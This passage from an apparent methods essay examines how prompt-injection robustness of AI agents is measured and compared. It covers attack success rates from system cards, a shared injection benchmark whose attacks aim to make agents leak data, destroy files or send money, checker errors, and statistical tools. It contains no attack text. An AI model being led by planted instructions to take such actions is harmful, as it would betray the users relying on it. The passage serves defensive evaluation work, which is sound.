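4. For each secret weakness, the organisers prepare a version of the agent with that weakness fixed. A suite has found the weakness if one of its tests fails repeatedly on the original agent and passes reliably on the fixed version.
5. Each suite's score is the share of the secret weaknesses it found.

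Having designers pursue different goals answers part of Chen and colleagues' objection, because the suites would come from realistic ways of working and not just random sampling. Scoring each suite on many weaknesses avoids the limit on yes-or-no correlations. Keeping the list secret stops designers from choosing coverage items to match the answers.

The fixed versions would be the hardest part to produce. A developer can repair a faulty permission check without changing anything else, but retraining a model to resist one attack may change its behaviour everywhere. The organisers could start with weaknesses they can fix outside the model, for example by blocking one source of outside text.

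Cost would limit the number of suites. Thirty suites of 60 tests, with five runs per test, would need 9,000 runs on each agent, not counting runs on the fixed versions. At Bhardwaj's estimated cost per run, that is $45,000 to $135,000 per agent. For the random suites, the organisers would need to run each test in the common pool only five times, and could then combine the results into as many suites as they liked.

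## Can coverage make robustness results comparable across systems?

Two agents can be compared fairly only if they faced similar tests. A shared coverage list can show where the tests differ, but it cannot ensure that the attackers were equally strong or the scoring equally accurate. The attack rates that AI companies publish show how much attacker strength and scoring accuracy matter.

### One model, several attack rates

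AI companies usually publish a system card with each new model that describes how they tested it. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 broke down attack success rates by type of software, number of attempts and safeguards. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. On a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate was 57.1% after 200 attempts.

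The last two figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind have 14 scenarios, so three scenarios probably withstood all 200 attempts even without safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives, for each test, the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The figures below are for the model with "thinking" on, meaning it reasons before it acts.

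| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards: attempts | Without safeguards: scenarios | With safeguards: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Coding and the graphical interface have almost identical attempt rates but very different weaknesses. About 45 coding attacks succeeded, spread over a third of the scenarios, while all 15 or so successful attacks on the graphical interface came from one scenario. A developer could look for a single cause of the graphical interface failures, but probably not of the coding failures.

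The browser result attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the 0% figure but noted that it holds only with auto mode on. Auto mode scans incoming content for hidden instructions and blocks actions that look dangerous. Without these safeguards, the older Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, with 0.93% of injection attempts succeeding against it.

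Zero failures in 129 scenarios also leaves some doubt about an agent's robustness. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, an agent that fails in 2.3% of scenarios would still have a 5% chance of passing all 129.

### When the attacker gets stronger

In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that included new results for Opus 5. The coding tests used two versions of Shade, an automatic attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. The newer version had trained longer and on more varied attacks. Each version had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios, and the table gives the share that succeeded without Anthropic's filter for hidden instructions.

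| Model, with thinking | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 went from second place to last. Attempted coverage, measured against a list of scenarios, would be 100% in both columns, so coverage alone would not reveal that the first column was a much weaker test. Anthropic considers the test with the stronger attacker more permissive than real conditions, because that attacker practised on the test scenarios and had far more attempts than a real attacker could safely make.

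The names in the table also don't show which model answered. When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocks a request, an older model can answer instead. With the stronger attacker, about 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1 went to Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came from those replies, and none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 56.87% is therefore the rate for Fable 5.1 and its fallback together. It was also measured without the filter for hidden instructions that Anthropic runs in many of its products. With the filter on, the rate was 12.80%. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the successor to Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in November.

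These substitutions probably also explain why Opus 5's rate against the older attacker was 0.56% in July and 2.68% in September. The September tests included the fallback, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests that received a valid reply.

A wrong setting can have a similar effect. Gray Swan found that earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because a default had changed in Anthropic's software. On the graphical interface, Opus 5's rate under that label was 0.39% in July, with one of 14 scenarios broken. In September, with the setting corrected and the fallback on, it was 3.57%, with four broken.

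### A benchmark that several companies share

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark is the closest thing to a common test. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the public competition that produced its attacks, in a paper with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants wrote attacks meant to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or send money. Gray Swan then removed duplicates and kept the attacks that worked on several models.

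The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company. The September version had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Opus 5's figure rose to 4.8%. Much of the rise may come from the added scenarios and attacks, though the September tests also included the fallback. Because the two tests differ, their scores are not directly comparable.

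An overall score also depends on the mix of software tested. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% overall within 15 attempts, but 4.1% on graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. If half the scenarios had used graphical interfaces and a quarter each of the others, its overall score would have been 2.1%. Gray Swan did not run the graphical scenarios on Qwen 3.8, so that model's overall score excludes the type of software on which Fable 5.1 did worst.

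Participants in attack competitions also tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic therefore reported only models that had not been targets. It also warns that other companies' models may have had extra safeguards, since Gray Swan tested them through those companies' public services.

OpenAI's own tests ranked its models in the reverse order of Gray Swan's July benchmark. In OpenAI's tests, hidden instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

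| Model | OpenAI's average rate | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Newer models have replaced all three. OpenAI's figures are close together, so its ranking may not be reliable, but neither test can substitute for the other.

OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol to jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules. Jailbreaks are a different threat from instructions hidden in a web page. Google DeepMind's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash come from yet another attacker, with 150 attempts per scenario.

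No formula can convert results from one attempt budget to another. Single Gray Swan attempts against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one in 15 would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. Some scenarios are much easier to break than others, so extra attempts often break the same ones again.

### Eighty percent of what?

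Suppose two teams both report 80% coverage. Team 1 covered 16 of the 20 items on its list, Team 2 covered 40 of the 50 items on its list, and the lists share 15 items. Team 1 missed four items, so it covered at least 11 of the shared ones. Team 2 missed ten, so it may have covered as few as five.

If testers publish their lists and the items they covered, readers can compare the agents on the shared items, which a percentage alone does not allow. Each list also needs a version number so that readers can tell when testers have added items, as Gray Swan did between July and September.

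### A better agent meets more attacks

Because a clumsy agent may never reach the page with the attack on it, the overall attack success rate is a product of two probabilities:

P(attack succeeds) = P(agent sees it) × P(attack succeeds, given that the agent sees it)

| | Sees the attack | Obeys once it sees it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable agent | 40% | 20% | 8.0% |
| More capable agent | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

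In this invented example, the more capable agent resists attacks twice as well but has the worse overall rate. The overall rate is useful for measuring the harm users would face if they gave both agents the same work, while the rate after exposure is a better measure of resistance.

Testers can make exposure more equal by starting each agent from a checkpoint just before the attack, or by choosing the attack's position to suit each agent, as Jin and colleagues did on phones. Anthropic selects its browser scenarios so that the model always encounters the attack. Equal exposure doesn't make results fully comparable, though, because a weak agent may obey an attack but fail to carry it out. This might help to explain why Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, did worst in OpenAI's test, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

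Discarding the runs in which an agent never saw the attack can introduce a different bias. A weak agent may see only attacks near the start of a task, while a strong agent also sees those at the end, which may be harder to resist. The fairest comparison uses only the attacks that both agents saw.

### When the scorer is wrong

An agent's score also reflects mistakes by the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each run passed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed the full record of every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

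The audit found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a plausible range of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task, and in the other seven the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
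| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual computer that had no battery data. On WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the checker rejected the answer. The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, since a checker that misjudges 10% of failures has about an 8% chance of making no mistakes in 24 runs.

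Even the auditors disagreed about how many verdicts were wrong. On the 104 runs they all reviewed, the share ranged from 7.7% according to one language model to 20.2% according to one group of people. Those runs were unusually hard because they included every disagreement between the models.

*VeriCUA* (2026), which uses an agent to check another agent's work, found similar mistakes in OSWorld's official checker. It passed 28 runs that the official checker had failed, and the checker was wrong about roughly 18 of them.

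Dong and colleagues audited only failures, but a checker can also pass a run that should fail. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 high-quality web runs that human annotators had labelled successful and rejected eight of them (27%). In one of the rejected runs, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot.

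If *s* is the recorded success rate, *a* the share of passes that are wrong and *b* the share of failures in which the agent had really succeeded, then

corrected success rate = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*

For an agent with a recorded pass rate of 60%, if 10.7% of the recorded failures were really passes (*b*), as in Dong and colleagues' audit, correcting them would raise the rate by about four points. If 27% of the recorded passes were really failures (*a*), correcting those would lower it by about 16. The two error rates come from different samples, so they should not be used to correct a real benchmark, but they show why testers have to check passes as well as failures.

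Small checker errors matter even more for attacks, because their success rates are so low. If an attack succeeds in 0.1% of runs and the checker wrongly reports a success in another 0.1%, the published rate will be twice the true one.

### Repeated runs and unclear tasks

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, who found that an agent could solve many tasks once but far fewer every time, use a measure called Pass^*k*. It estimates the chance that *k* runs of a task will all succeed. If *c* of *n* recorded runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs:

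C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose an agent completes a task in eight of ten runs. Its average success rate is 80%, but the chance that three runs drawn from those ten all succeed is 47%, because only 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no failures. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 100%, since only two runs failed. A company could truthfully publish any of these numbers. For ordinary tasks, the user needs every run to succeed, so the matching measure is Pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* runs succeed, which is also the most demanding of the three. An attacker needs only one success, so attacks should be measured by the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts.

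Running both agents on the same scenarios makes it easier to detect a real difference. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores the scenarios where both agents had the same result. If *b* scenarios favour one agent and *c* favour the other, the test calculates

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Suppose Agent A withstands attacks in 148 of 200 scenarios and Agent B in 136. If each agent faced a different set of scenarios, the gap of 12 could easily be chance. But if they faced the same scenarios, and A alone withstood 18 while B alone withstood 6, McNemar's test gives (18 − 6)² ÷ (18 + 6) = 6. A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than about 5% of the time, so this is good evidence that A is more robust on these scenarios.

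The wording of the tasks can also change the gap between agents. On the original OSWorld tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of runs and GPT-5, working through Agent S3, in 57.6% (newer models have since replaced both). With the instructions rewritten to make the success criteria explicit, the rates rose to 73.1% and 68.1%. The gap fell from 12.6 points to 5.0, so much of the original gap depended on how each agent interpreted vague instructions.

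### Counting failures without a list

Teams that cannot agree on a list of attacks or disturbances can still compare how quickly they find new kinds of failure. They give both agents tests drawn at random from the same pool, group the failures into types, and plot the number of types found against the number of runs. This is called a discovery curve. Two invented agents might produce these results:

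| Runs | Failure types found, Agent A | Failure types found, Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7 |
| 200 | 16 | 9 |
| 300 | 20 | 9 |
| 400 | 23 | 10 |

Agent B's curve has almost levelled off, while Agent A is still producing about three new types per 100 runs. If one team had done 1,000 runs and the other 400, they could repeatedly pick 400 of the 1,000 at random, average the number of types found, and compare that average with the count from the other team's 400 runs.

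A formula called the Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next run will show a new type. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Marcel Böhme applied it to software testing in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), which treats program behaviours like species that a biologist samples in the wild. If *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once in *n* runs, then

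P(the next run shows a new type) ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*

Suppose 12 of Agent A's 23 failure types appeared only once in the 400 runs. The estimated chance that the next run from the same pool will show a new type is then 12 ÷ 400, or 3%. This works because a run picked at random from the 400 has a 3% chance of being one of the 12 that contain a type found in no other run, and the next run should have about the same chance of showing something new. With only 12 such types, the estimate is rough, and the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 5%.

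The result also gives a measure of coverage that doesn't require a list. A 3% chance of a new failure type means a 97% chance that the next run will either pass or fail in a familiar way. It doesn't mean that testers have found 97% of the types. If five types appeared exactly twice, the species formula that Bhardwaj uses for an agent's paths gives a total of 23 + 12² ÷ (2 × 5), or about 37 types. Testers would still have missed about 14 of them, each very rare.

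The Good-Turing estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The tests come at random from an unchanging pool.** The 3% does not apply to a new kind of attack that the pool lacks.
- **The runs are independent.** If the agent remembers earlier runs, or one server fault spoils 20 runs in a row, the count is misleading.
- **The agent stays the same.** An update or a different fallback model starts a new experiment.
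- **Each run shows at most one type.** If a run can show several, *f*₁ ÷ *n* estimates the average number of new types per run.
- **Testers group failures consistently.** Suppose Agent A failed 46 times in all. If they count every different wording as a type, all 46 may be unique, and the estimate rises to 11.5%. If they use four broad kinds of harm, each may appear many times, and the estimate falls to zero.

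The last problem resembles state abstraction in app exploration, where the rule for merging screens changes the coverage score. Both teams therefore have to use the same grouping rule, preferably one they chose before seeing the results.

The first assumption rules out most automatic attackers, because they use earlier results to choose the next test. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that estimates designed for random testing seriously understate the remaining risk when the search adapts. A team could run its adaptive attacker separately and use the formula only for the random tests.

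A flat curve doesn't prove robustness either. If Agent B fails early in most tasks, it may keep failing in the same few ways and never get far enough to show others. The estimate also gives a misspelled file name the same weight as a deleted file, so testers should report serious failures separately.

### An example report

The table below shows a hypothetical report on Agents A and B as mail assistants. The list has 40 items, one for each combination of eight places where outsiders can write and five kinds of attack. For each item, testers wrote two attacks without access to either agent and ran each attack five times on each agent, for 400 runs per agent. Another 400 runs per agent used tests drawn at random from a shared pool and produced the discovery curves above.

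| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Product as sold, safeguards on, no fallback model | Same |
| List | Mail list, version 1.2, 40 items | Same |
| Attack budget | 2 fixed attacks per item | Same |
| Repeats | 5 runs per attack | Same |
| Runs in which the agent saw the attack | 380 of 400 | 240 of 400 |
| Attempted coverage | 40 of 40 (100%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Successful coverage | 18 of 40 (45%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
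| Attack success, all runs | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| Attack success, runs in which the agent saw the attack | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Oracle errors, attacks | 1 of 100 checked verdicts | 1 of 100 checked verdicts |
| Ordinary tasks completed, average | 78% | 52% |
| Ordinary tasks completed in all 5 runs | 61% | 30% |
| Oracle errors, tasks | 2 of 50 passes, 6 of 50 failures | 2 of 50 passes, 6 of 50 failures |
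| Chance that the next random run shows a new failure type | 3% | 0.5% |

An item counts as attempted only if the agent saw an attack there at least once.

Agents A and B obeyed the attacks they saw about equally often, but Agent B saw far fewer. Its overall attack success rate was therefore lower, at 7.5% of runs compared with 12.0% for Agent A, and a buyer who had only those rates would choose it. The item-by-item results, which the testers would publish with the table, show the same pattern. On the 28 items that both agents reached, attacks succeeded at least once on 11 for Agent A and 10 for Agent B. Attacks on Agent A also succeeded at least once on seven of the 12 items that Agent B never reached.

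Correcting for the oracle's errors slightly narrows the gap between the agents on ordinary tasks. Agent A stays at about 78%, but Agent B rises to about 56% because it had more failures that the oracle could misjudge. Agent A is still clearly better at these tasks.

The report does not establish which agent resists attacks better. To find out, the testers could start Agent B from checkpoints at the 12 missing items and run the same attacks. If the attacks succeeded as often as they did against Agent A, Agent B's lower attack success rate would have come from failing to reach those items.
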